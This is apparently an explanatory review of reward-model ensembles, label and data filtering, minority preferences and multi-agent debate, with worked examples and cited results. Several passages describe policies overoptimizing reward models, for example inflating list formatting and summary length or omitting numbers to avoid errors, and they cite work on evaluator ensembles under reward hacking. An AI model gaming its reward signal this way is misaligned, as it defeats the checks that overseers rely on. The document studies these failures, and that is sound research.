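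Suppose three reward models score two responses, one familiar in style and one that is correct but unusual.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unusual but correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The unusual response has the higher mean score but also the lower minimum, so it loses if the ensemble uses the minimum. Under the variance penalty it scores 0.70 − 0.08λ and loses once λ exceeds 1.25. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the variance would be a hundred times as large and the threshold would fall to 0.125. The same λ can therefore be a mild penalty for one set of reward models and a severe one for another.

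The same scores could also come from a bad response that the first two models overrate. The minimum would then be the best rule, because only the third model would be right.

Penalizing disagreement between reward models tends to penalize unfamiliar responses. Reward models trained on the same comparisons give similar scores to responses that resemble those comparisons, because the data largely determine the scores there. Scores for other responses depend more on random choices in training, such as a model's initial parameters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in such choices. Their accuracy on familiar data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different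 ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Unusual responses are more likely to cause disagreement, whether they are good or bad.

### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label pairs of responses. On those labels they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. Human annotators often disagree, so in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels. They used each ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses and checked the choice against the gold model.

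All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, in which the selected responses got better and then worse as the number of candidates grew. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. Coste and colleagues note that the minimum can lower performance because it is so conservative.

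Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members had separate initial training with ensembles whose members shared it and differed only in the final stage. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared initial training and 90% for one with separate initial training.

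The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. These results don't suggest that caution is usually worthwhile, though the reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and are now old.

No ensemble prevented the mistakes its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to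 penalise.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to ensemble members all extrapolating, in some cases, in the same wrong direction when a response is far from their training data. Disagreement is therefore an unreliable measure of how unfamiliar a response is, as well as of how good it is. A cautious rule can reject a good, slightly unusual response because the members disagree about it, and accept a bad, extremely unusual one because they agree.

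### Errors that every evaluator shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of this limit. In a simple version, evaluator *j* gives a response the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where *q* is the response's true quality, *c* is an error that all the evaluators share and *u*ⱼ is evaluator *j*'s own error. If these errors are independent and there are *J* evaluators, then

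$$\text{variance of the mean score's error} = \operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Adding evaluators reduces the effect of their separate errors but leaves the shared error unchanged, which is also why a panel's effective number of votes has a ceiling. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, so evaluators can disagree a great deal even when their average is accurate, or agree closely when it is badly wrong.

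Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be identified from the evaluators' scores alone. Suppose every evaluator scores a response at 0.6. Its true quality could be 0.6 with no shared error, 0.3 with a shared error of +0.3, or 0.9 with a shared error of −0.3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a proof checker or a known answer.

Researchers usually discuss the case in which all the evaluators overrate a bad response, but the proof applies equally to a good response that they all underrate. None of the three rules can correct that error. Taking the minimum also risks rejecting a good response that only one evaluator underrates.

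Human preference labels are one likely reason that the reward models in an ensemble underrate the same responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their evidence as showing that annotators tend to prefer the response to which a language model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias, and so would every member of an ensemble trained on them.

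Language models that act as judges can have a similar bias. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes judges that prefer a response containing well-known facts or idioms to one that follows the instruction precisely. Still, some preference for familiar text is reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that although human writing is often hard for a model to predict, text deliberately sampled to be improbable is often defective.

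### How often do ensembles reject good responses?

There are few direct measurements. Most experiments report the average quality of the chosen responses, which can rise even as a system rejects more of the good ones. A formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows how. Suppose a share *p* of responses is correct, and a reward model approves a share α of the wrong responses and misses a share β of the correct ones. An approved response is then correct with probability

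$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If one response in ten is correct and a reward model misjudges 10% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, half of the responses it approves are correct. A stricter model might approve only 5% of the wrong responses but reject 40% of the correct ones, and 57% of the responses it approves would be correct. With enough samples to find an approved response for nearly every prompt, the stricter model looks better on average, although it rejects four times as many correct responses. This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every prompt. If the rejected correct responses are concentrated on prompts whose correct answers look unusual, the stricter model will fail on those prompts much more often.

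Afrin and Shihab come closest to measuring how often an ensemble ranks correct responses too low. They used SmolLM2-360M, a very weak model that solves about 3% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, to generate 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. Five evaluators then scored the solutions. The results imply that at least one solution was correct for about 44 problems. Selecting by mean score gave a correct solution for 12 of these and missed the other 32. Selecting by minimum score and selecting with a variance penalty each gave a correct solution for 13, and using the best single evaluator did so for nine.

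The ensemble thus missed nearly three quarters of the problems it could have got right. But the cautious rules did no worse than the mean, with a difference of less than one percentage point (95% interval about −2 to +4 points). Most of the missed solutions were therefore lost under every rule, which suggests that evaluators' shared errors were a bigger problem here than excessive caution. Evaluators may also have been poor at judging arithmetic in general, so the result doesn't show that they marked solutions down for being unusual.

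GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, tested cautious rules on panels in which some judges were deliberately given wrong target answers. They trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems, each with a panel of eight judges. A judge gave a response 1 if it matched the judge's own target answer and 0 otherwise. Six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target. They compared the mean score, the minimum score and the mean minus the standard deviation.

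The rules' behaviour follows from how many judges accept a response.

| Judges that accept | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.206 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.109 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.317 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even when six of the eight judges are right, taking the minimum score gives a correct response zero, because the other two reject it. Wrong responses also get zero, so the model learns nothing about which answers are correct. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score works when six judges are right, but when only three are, a correct response scores lower than one that every judge rejects. With scores of 0 and 1, this rule gives a response a positive score only if more than half the judges accept it.

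GX-Chen and colleagues' own method has the model write several responses to a problem. It takes the highest score each judge gave to any of the responses, then averages these scores across the judges. A response that only one judge accepts can therefore still earn credit, as long as no other response in the group satisfies that judge. This method was more robust to wrong judges than the mean or either cautious rule.

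The test was hard for the cautious rules, because real reward models give graded scores and seldom reject a response outright. The new method preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones. If eight judges have eight different targets and one is right, the ideal model under this method gives each answer an eighth of the time, so something else has to identify the correct one.

Yu, Wu and Block provide the best evidence that penalising unusual responses can help. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical responses. It predicts less accurately on unusual ones, so they used the size of its error as a penalty. The accuracy of the chosen response from 512 candidates was:

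| Benchmark | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. An earlier study, *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), suggests this may be because reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar responses and sometimes give wrong ones the highest scores. If high scores for unusual responses are usually mistakes, penalising unusual responses will do more good than harm.

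Part of the gain may come from formatting, though. The MATH-500 figures are far too low for this model, which got 43.9% of single answers right when Zuo and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. The checking software probably rejected many correct answers because they weren't in the required format. Yu and colleagues say that their penalty favours responses in that format, so it may have selected for answers the software could read as well as for correct ones. They also criticise an earlier method as too conservative, saying it blocks better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their evidence is that the method struggled to beat well-tuned best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't show how many good responses it blocked.

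The evidence that models' responses have become too similar is also disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from comparing responses to the same prompt, which naturally have a lot in common. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the wider claim is true. Even if it is, that wouldn't show ensembles are responsible, since single reward models trained on the same preferences could have the same effect.

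### Minority preferences

When a correct solution loses to a wrong one, checking both against a known answer can reveal the error. Many disagreements about responses can't be settled this way. If 60% of people prefer a short explanation and 40% a detailed one, the 40% haven't made a mistake, but no verifier can show that the detailed explanation is correct either. The developer has to decide whose preference the model should serve.

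Developers often decide whether to keep minority judgments when they prepare the labels, before they train any reward model. If three of five annotators prefer response A to response B, a majority label records only that A is better, as it would after a unanimous vote. Training on the proportions would move A's score toward a lead of about 0.41 points over B's, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A is preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on the majority label instead pushes the lead as high as training allows. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained in these two ways, using datasets that record several judgments per pair.

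Sometimes there is no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the "majority" expert label in those cases depends on a convention for breaking ties. Other datasets publish only combined scores, so readers can't check how often this happens in them.

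Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called one slightly better. People this inconsistent will also disagree with each other, even if their tastes are identical.

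But treating all disagreement as noise assumes that combining the labels recovers a single true preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies this assumption in the standard method. Coste and colleagues built it into their experiment by reversing labels at random, so every dissenting label was an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that dissent can also reflect an ambiguous question or a real difference in values. If a group consistently prefers something else, its labels would not cancel out like random errors, and the reward model would learn to give low scores to the responses that group prefers.

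A few votes are often not enough to tell these explanations apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that three annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It suggests that majority labels make models overconfident on the posts where people disagree, but notes that a two-to-one split could just mean that one annotator misread the post. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models have the same problem.

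Averaging rewards can fail completely when preferences conflict. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model with two reward functions, one of which rewarded exactly what the other penalised. The average reward was zero for every output, so ordinary training taught the model nothing. Their method, which keeps the rewards separate, taught it to produce the outputs that each function rewarded. In another experiment, four reward functions each rewarded only correct mathematics solutions of a certain length. Training on the average produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while their method produced all four lengths with no loss of accuracy.

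Their theory also gives the mix of outputs the method should produce. If 70% of the weight is on one preference and 30% on another, and the model writes two responses at a time, the ideal split is 70% to 30%. With eight responses at a time, it is about 53% to 47%. Group size therefore affects a minority preference's share of the outputs, so a developer who chooses it for technical reasons is also choosing how much each preference counts.

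Another approach is to give each person a separate reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns a few shared reward functions, then uses a handful of each person's comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gives each function. Someone with rare tastes no longer has to be outvoted. On a factual question, though, the same method could give people who share a misconception a reward model that favors answers that repeat it.

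## Does filtering out unusual training data remove correct data?

Outlier filters act on training data, while votes and reward models act on answers a model has already produced. Most large datasets contain some wrong labels, spam and garbled text, and training on these can make a model less accurate. Checking every example by hand is rarely practical, so developers use programs to delete the ones that look faulty.

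Without an answer key, the filter has to compare each example with the rest of the data, or with the predictions of a model trained on similar data. A correct example that resembles few others can look just like a mistake, and if the filter deletes it, the model being trained can't learn from it.

### How filters choose what to delete

Some filters use a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicted an example. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example's label, so a label with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 and one with 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. In *PP-DocBee2*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for a small model that answers questions about documents. They used a larger model to compute each example's loss, then deleted every example whose loss was more than two standard deviations above the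 mean.

*Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) describes confident learning, which compares each label with the prediction of a model that never trained on that example. A program splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and has it predict the labels of the fourth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction. For each class, the program averages the probabilities that the models gave that class on the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold. The program flags an example if the predicted probability of a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold. For instance, if the threshold for "car" is 0.80 and a photograph labelled "airplane" gets a probability of 0.85 for "car", the program flags the photograph. The label may be wrong, or the photograph may show an airplane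 from an angle that is rare in the dataset.

Dataset cartography records the average probability that a model gives to each example's label over several passes through the training data (epochs), and how much that probability varies. Examples with a low average and little variation are called "hard to learn" and are the main candidates for label errors. Models tend to learn simple, widely shared patterns first, so a correct example of a rare pattern can stay in this group alongside the mislabelled ones.

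Other filters use a vote, flagging an example if most of the nearest examples have a different label. Most web text has no labels, so filters for it score each page with a quality classifier or measure how predictable the text is to a language model.

| Filter | What makes an example suspect | What plays the part of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| High loss | A model gives its label a low probability | The data that the model learned from |
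| Confident learning | Models trained on other examples predict another label | The rest of the dataset |
| Dataset cartography | Its label keeps a low probability throughout training | Patterns shared by many training examples |
| Nearest neighbours | Most similar examples have another label | Typically the nearest 5 to 50 examples |
| Text quality | It scores poorly or is hard to predict | The text used to build the classifier or language model |
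| Consensus filter | A synthetic solution doesn't give the most common answer | The other solutions to the same question |

### Why a good filter can delete mostly correct examples

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 200 are mislabelled, 300 are correct but rare, and 9,500 are correct and ordinary. A filter flags 80% of the mislabelled examples, 40% of the rare ones and 1% of the ordinary ones.

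| Group | Before | Flagged | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Correct but rare | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Correct and ordinary | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 375 | 9,625 |

The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 2% to 0.4%, but 215 of the 375 examples it deletes (57%) are correct. It deletes 40% of the rare group's examples and 1% of the ordinary group's.

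If the dataset had 2,000 mislabelled examples and 7,700 ordinary ones, the same filter would delete 1,797 examples, and only 11% of those would be correct. The rare group would still lose 40% of its examples. People who check the flagged labels can therefore find that nearly all of them are wrong even though the filter removes much of the rare data.

The damage also depends on how many examples of each rare kind the data contains. If the filter flagged examples independently, a kind with one example would disappear 40% of the time, and a kind with five would disappear about 1% of the time. In practice, a filter will probably delete all five more often than that, because similar examples tend to get similar predictions.

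### What people found when they checked flagged labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets. Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they looked at only a random sample of the flagged examples. The study counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

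| Dataset | Contents | Flagged examples checked | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 26% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 73% |
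| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% |

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Deleting every flagged example would have removed mostly correct data from four of the ten datasets.

The definition of an error was also broad. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as wrong, 597 were on images where most workers thought both the original label and the proposed one applied. For another 598, no option won a majority. Most workers rejected the original label on the remaining 1,721 images, or 32% of all flagged images.

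Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including some that the filter had not flagged, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowdworkers' five. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Without the images to which both labels applied, the figures were 28.3% and 6.9%. Because ImageNet's validation set has about eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones, deleting the flagged images would leave about three quarters of the errors in place by the first count and about two thirds by the second. By the first count, it would also remove roughly 3,200 correct labels. These estimates are rough because the experts reviewed the same number of images from nearly every class.

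Some of the correctly labelled images that the filter flagged were unusual examples of their class. One showed only part of an old sewing machine, and another showed an airplane from inside the cockpit, looking out at the runway. A third was probably a badly drawn 5. Northcutt and colleagues don't count how many of the false alarms were unusual examples, so their figures don't provide a measured value for the 40% in the example above.

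Filters of this type can also miss errors that annotators make consistently. If most pictures of one animal are labeled with another animal's name, a model will learn the wrong name, and the filter may then flag the few correct labels as errors. Northcutt and colleagues found signs that models do learn such errors. They compared 34 models on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. The model that agreed most with the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected labels, while the model that agreed least, ResNet-18, ranked first. The filter probably exaggerated the size of this reversal, because it used ResNet-50, a model similar to ResNet-18, to find the images and propose the corrections.

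### Why rare examples matter for accuracy

A single rare example affects few future cases, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that these effects add up because many datasets have a long tail, with a few very common kinds of example and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, angles and backgrounds.

Suppose a kind of bird appears once in a dataset of *n* examples, and the model can't infer its label from the others. The model will recognise this kind again only if it memorises that one label. If the kind makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, memorising the label can correct about 1/*n* of all future predictions, but if the kind almost never recurs, memorising it gains almost nothing. You can't tell from a single example how common its kind is, so a model that ignores all such examples also loses the useful ones.

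The cost of failing to learn one of these examples is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. If α is the frequency of a kind and E is an average over all kinds, this is

$$\tau_1=\frac{E\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{E\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a kind appears exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The cost is at least 0.47/*n* per example, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible model would be wrong about 15% of the time. A model that didn't learn the single examples would be wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

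Feldman was explaining why successful models memorise so much and did not evaluate filters. But a model can't memorise an example that a filter has deleted, so deleting it causes the same loss of accuracy. The argument gives no reason to keep mislabelled examples of common kinds, because many other examples show the right label and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Filters should therefore work best on examples that resemble many others and worst on those with no close match.

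Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined an example's memorisation score as how much more likely a model is to predict its label when trained with the example than without it. To estimate these scores for ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points.

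The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included mislabelled ones as well as correct but unusual ones. Pairs of training and test images provide more direct evidence. For 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), Feldman and Zhang found at least one memorised training image that raised the chance of a correct prediction by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, there was only one such training image, and in most pairs the two images looked alike. Deleting that training image would make the model noticeably worse on the matching test image.

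*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites support for the theory from image and language tasks. It also notes that memorisation can make a model worse if many labels are wrong.

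### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

A filter would do less harm if it could separate rare examples from wrong ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed separating them by how quickly a model forgets them. They split the training data in half and trained a model on the first half until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. They then trained it on only the second half and recorded when it stopped giving each first-half example its original label.

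The model should forget a mislabelled picture of a cat quickly, because the second half has many similar cats with the right label. A rare but correct example has few similar examples in the second half, so little in the new data contradicts it. Maini and colleagues proved that, with enough further training, a simplified linear model forgets both kinds, but forgets the mislabelled example much sooner.

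They tested the method by giving random wrong labels to 10% of the images in several datasets. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time scored 0.938 and the time taken to learn an example 0.740, but the model's average confidence during the first round of training, a measure much like the one dataset cartography uses, scored 0.947. One of the first-round measures also did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100, so forgetting is not a clearly better way to find wrong labels.

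Filtering out the examples that a model forgets first is less likely to remove rare but correct ones than filtering out those it learns last. When Maini and colleagues deleted the examples that a model learned last, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further than when they deleted examples at random. Deleting the examples that it forgot first did less harm than random deletion, and raised accuracy when some labels were wrong. They also built a dataset in which each category had five subgroups of 32 to 500 images each. The model learned the small subgroups later than the large ones, but a subgroup's size had little to do with how soon the model forgot its images.

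Randomly changed labels are easier to detect than real annotation errors, because annotators often repeat the same mistake. If the second half of the data contains that mistake too, the model is unlikely to forget it. The method can also flag correct examples. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to tell horses from airplanes, the images it forgot first included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. The labels were right, but the model had been relying on the background. Deleting those images would remove evidence that the background doesn't reliably distinguish horses from airplanes.

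### Does deleting flagged examples improve the model?

Deletion can help a lot when many labels are wrong. *Step-E* (Du, 2025) trained a model on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the labels are real annotators' mistakes. After ten epochs, the method began leaving out the images with the highest loss, and by the end it excluded about 45% of the training images. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50.4%, compared with 60.5% for a model trained on correct labels. Choosing the images to delete only once raised accuracy to just 43.9%.

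Du's detection scores imply that about a third of the images left out at the end had correct labels, which would be roughly a quarter of all the correctly labelled images. Accuracy still rose because the method removed more wrong labels than right ones. Du warns that the method may remove minority or rare patterns, but reports only overall accuracy. Du also used the correct labels to estimate how many images to leave out, and most developers wouldn't have those labels.

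Huang and colleagues' model also improved on their document questions, from 812 to 845 out of 1,196, when they deleted training examples with a loss more than two standard deviations above the mean. Cutoffs of one and three standard deviations gave 836 and 832. They wanted to remove difficult examples as well as faulty ones, and did not report checking what the filter deleted. The deletions helped on this test, but some of the deleted examples may have been correct.

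Comparing a filter with random deletion helps separate the effect of which examples the filter removes from the effect of having less data. Shevchenko and Bruches made this comparison on three Russian-language datasets. They measured performance by macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases in each class and weights all classes equally.

| Dataset | Filter | Share deleted | No deletion | After filter | After random deletion |
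|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Confident learning | 3.8% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Emotions | Dataset cartography | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptable sentences | Confident learning | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Acceptable sentences | Dataset cartography | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Textual entailment | Confident learning | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
| Textual entailment | Dataset cartography | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

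The filters did better than random deletion in five of the six comparisons, and the sixth was almost a tie. This suggests that the deleted examples were less useful than average, though not necessarily mislabelled. Only one filter did better than keeping all the data, and its improvement, on the smallest dataset, amounts to about four of roughly 290 test examples. Each result comes from a single training run, and nobody checked the flagged labels by hand.

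The second dataset labels Russian sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, and most are acceptable. Yet 82% of the sentences that confident learning deleted, and 94% of those that cartography deleted, were labeled unacceptable. Shevchenko and Bruches suggest that annotators find these sentences harder to judge. They may also be more likely to be flagged because their class is small, especially by cartography, which used one cutoff for both classes. The scores may have fallen because most of the deleted sentences came from the class with less data.

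*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) found no benefit from deletion on a much larger dataset, which records whether each of 870,514 apps later disappeared from Google's app store. Researchers use these records to predict which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. Some apps are mislabeled for this purpose, because some developers withdraw their own apps and some apps that break the rules stay in the store.

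The study compared three filters. One flagged apps with unusual features, another flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label, and the third flagged apps whose label differed from a simple model's prediction. 7,598 apps had flags from all three filters, while 392,954, or 45% of the total, had a flag from at least one. Deleting the flagged apps from the training data lowered the prediction model's AUC every time.

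| Apps deleted from the training data | Number deleted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| Flagged by all three filters | 5,288 | 0.790 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.788 |
| Neighbours have the opposite label | 162,690 | 0.785 |
| Label differs from the prediction | 185,451 | 0.768 |

The filters may still have found wrong labels. The test data came from the same records, so a model that learned the true pattern would be marked wrong wherever a test label was wrong.

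Dobles Montalvan and colleagues looked for other evidence by training models on the flagged apps alone. The model trained on apps that all three filters had flagged scored an AUC of 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They interpret this as a sign of systematic errors in the labels, but the way the filters select apps could produce it even if every label were right. Suppose that 70 of 100 similar apps disappear and 30 stay. A filter that flags apps whose label differs from the prediction will flag the correct minority of 30 that stayed, and a model trained only on those will learn that such apps always stay.

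A model trained only on the apps with unusual features scored 0.60, which means many of those apps must follow the same patterns as the rest and are not simply mislabelled. The study also compared the labels with results from two malware scanners. Apps flagged by all three filters were only 0.43 times as common as expected among removed apps that both scanners had rated dangerous. This fits the idea that some of the flagged apps disappeared for other reasons, though an app can break the store's rules without containing malware.

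### Quality filters for web text

Developers of language models filter web text for quality before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These filters often score text by how closely it resembles text that people or another model rated highly. Even well-written text can get a low score if its dialect is rare in the rated text.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, is often underrepresented and misrepresented in public pretraining datasets. Filtering is one cause. The paper cites an earlier audit of C4, a large collection of web pages, which showed that C4's blocked-word list disproportionately removes text in this variety. The list blocks words regardless of who wrote them or what they meant, so it removes harmless pages along with abusive ones.

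Strict filtering can nevertheless produce better models on average. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested whether German has enough text for developers to discard most of it. Models that trained several times on a small, high-quality selection consistently beat models that trained once on a larger, less filtered one. They were still improving after seven passes over the most strictly filtered data.

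Average scores like these are a poor measure of performance on rare material. If 3% of a test covered rare topics or dialects and a filter lowered accuracy on those questions by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 points. A small improvement on the other 97% would offset that drop.

### Keeping only the solutions that agree

Developers also train models on solutions written by other models. Without an answer key, they can have a model solve each question several times and keep only the solutions that reach the most common answer. This is similar to using majority votes as training rewards, except that the developer selects the solutions once, before training begins.

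For Hariri and colleagues' most accurate model, such a filter would keep only wrong solutions to 26 of the 120 competition problems (22%). The model had also written correct solutions to 16 of those 26 problems, and the filter would delete them all.

A developer could instead drop any question whose solutions don't agree strongly. Suppose the model writes ten solutions and the filter requires at least eight to agree. A question the model gets right 95% of the time would pass 99% of the time. A question it gets right 60% of the time would pass with the correct answer only 17% of the time, even though the correct answer usually wins the vote. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that question would also pass 99% of the time. The stricter rule therefore removes many questions the model only sometimes solves, and keeps its most consistent mistakes.

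With an answer key, developers can keep a correct solution however rare it is, but some still filter by agreement. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict how much of a large model's solution a small model needs to see before it can solve a problem. They tested the small model with hints of 11 lengths, marked each result right or wrong, and removed questions that often produced the less common result. If "less common" refers to a question's own 11 results, the rule would penalise some questions whose results follow a regular pattern. For example, if the small model fails with the five shortest hints and succeeds with the six longest, the question has five minority results, the most possible, even though it shows how long a hint the model needs.

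## Does debate let a lone correct model persuade the others?

The methods described so far count, score or filter answers without letting the models respond to one another. Multi-agent debate adds a discussion before the vote. If only one model has the right answer, it can show the others its reasoning and could, in principle, persuade enough of them to form a majority.

Du, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). The models first answer independently. In each later round, every model receives the question again with the other models' latest answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. The vote comes after a fixed number of rounds. Du, Li and colleagues reported better results than from a single model or from a vote without discussion.

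Suppose two of three models answer A and the third gives the correct answer, B. If the third model fails to persuade the others, it can switch to A or keep B and be outvoted. The system returns A either way. If the model keeps B, the two-to-one split records the disagreement, and a later check can still overturn the vote. If it switches, the vote is unanimous and the final answers don't show that B was ever proposed. Counts of final splits therefore miss every correct model that switched earlier. This limitation applies to He and colleagues' finding that the lone model was right in 25.5% of split debates.

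### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different kind of debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The number of models that favour an answer makes no difference. The proposal rests on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, which would let a judge supervise models with more knowledge than the judge has. In a first test, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

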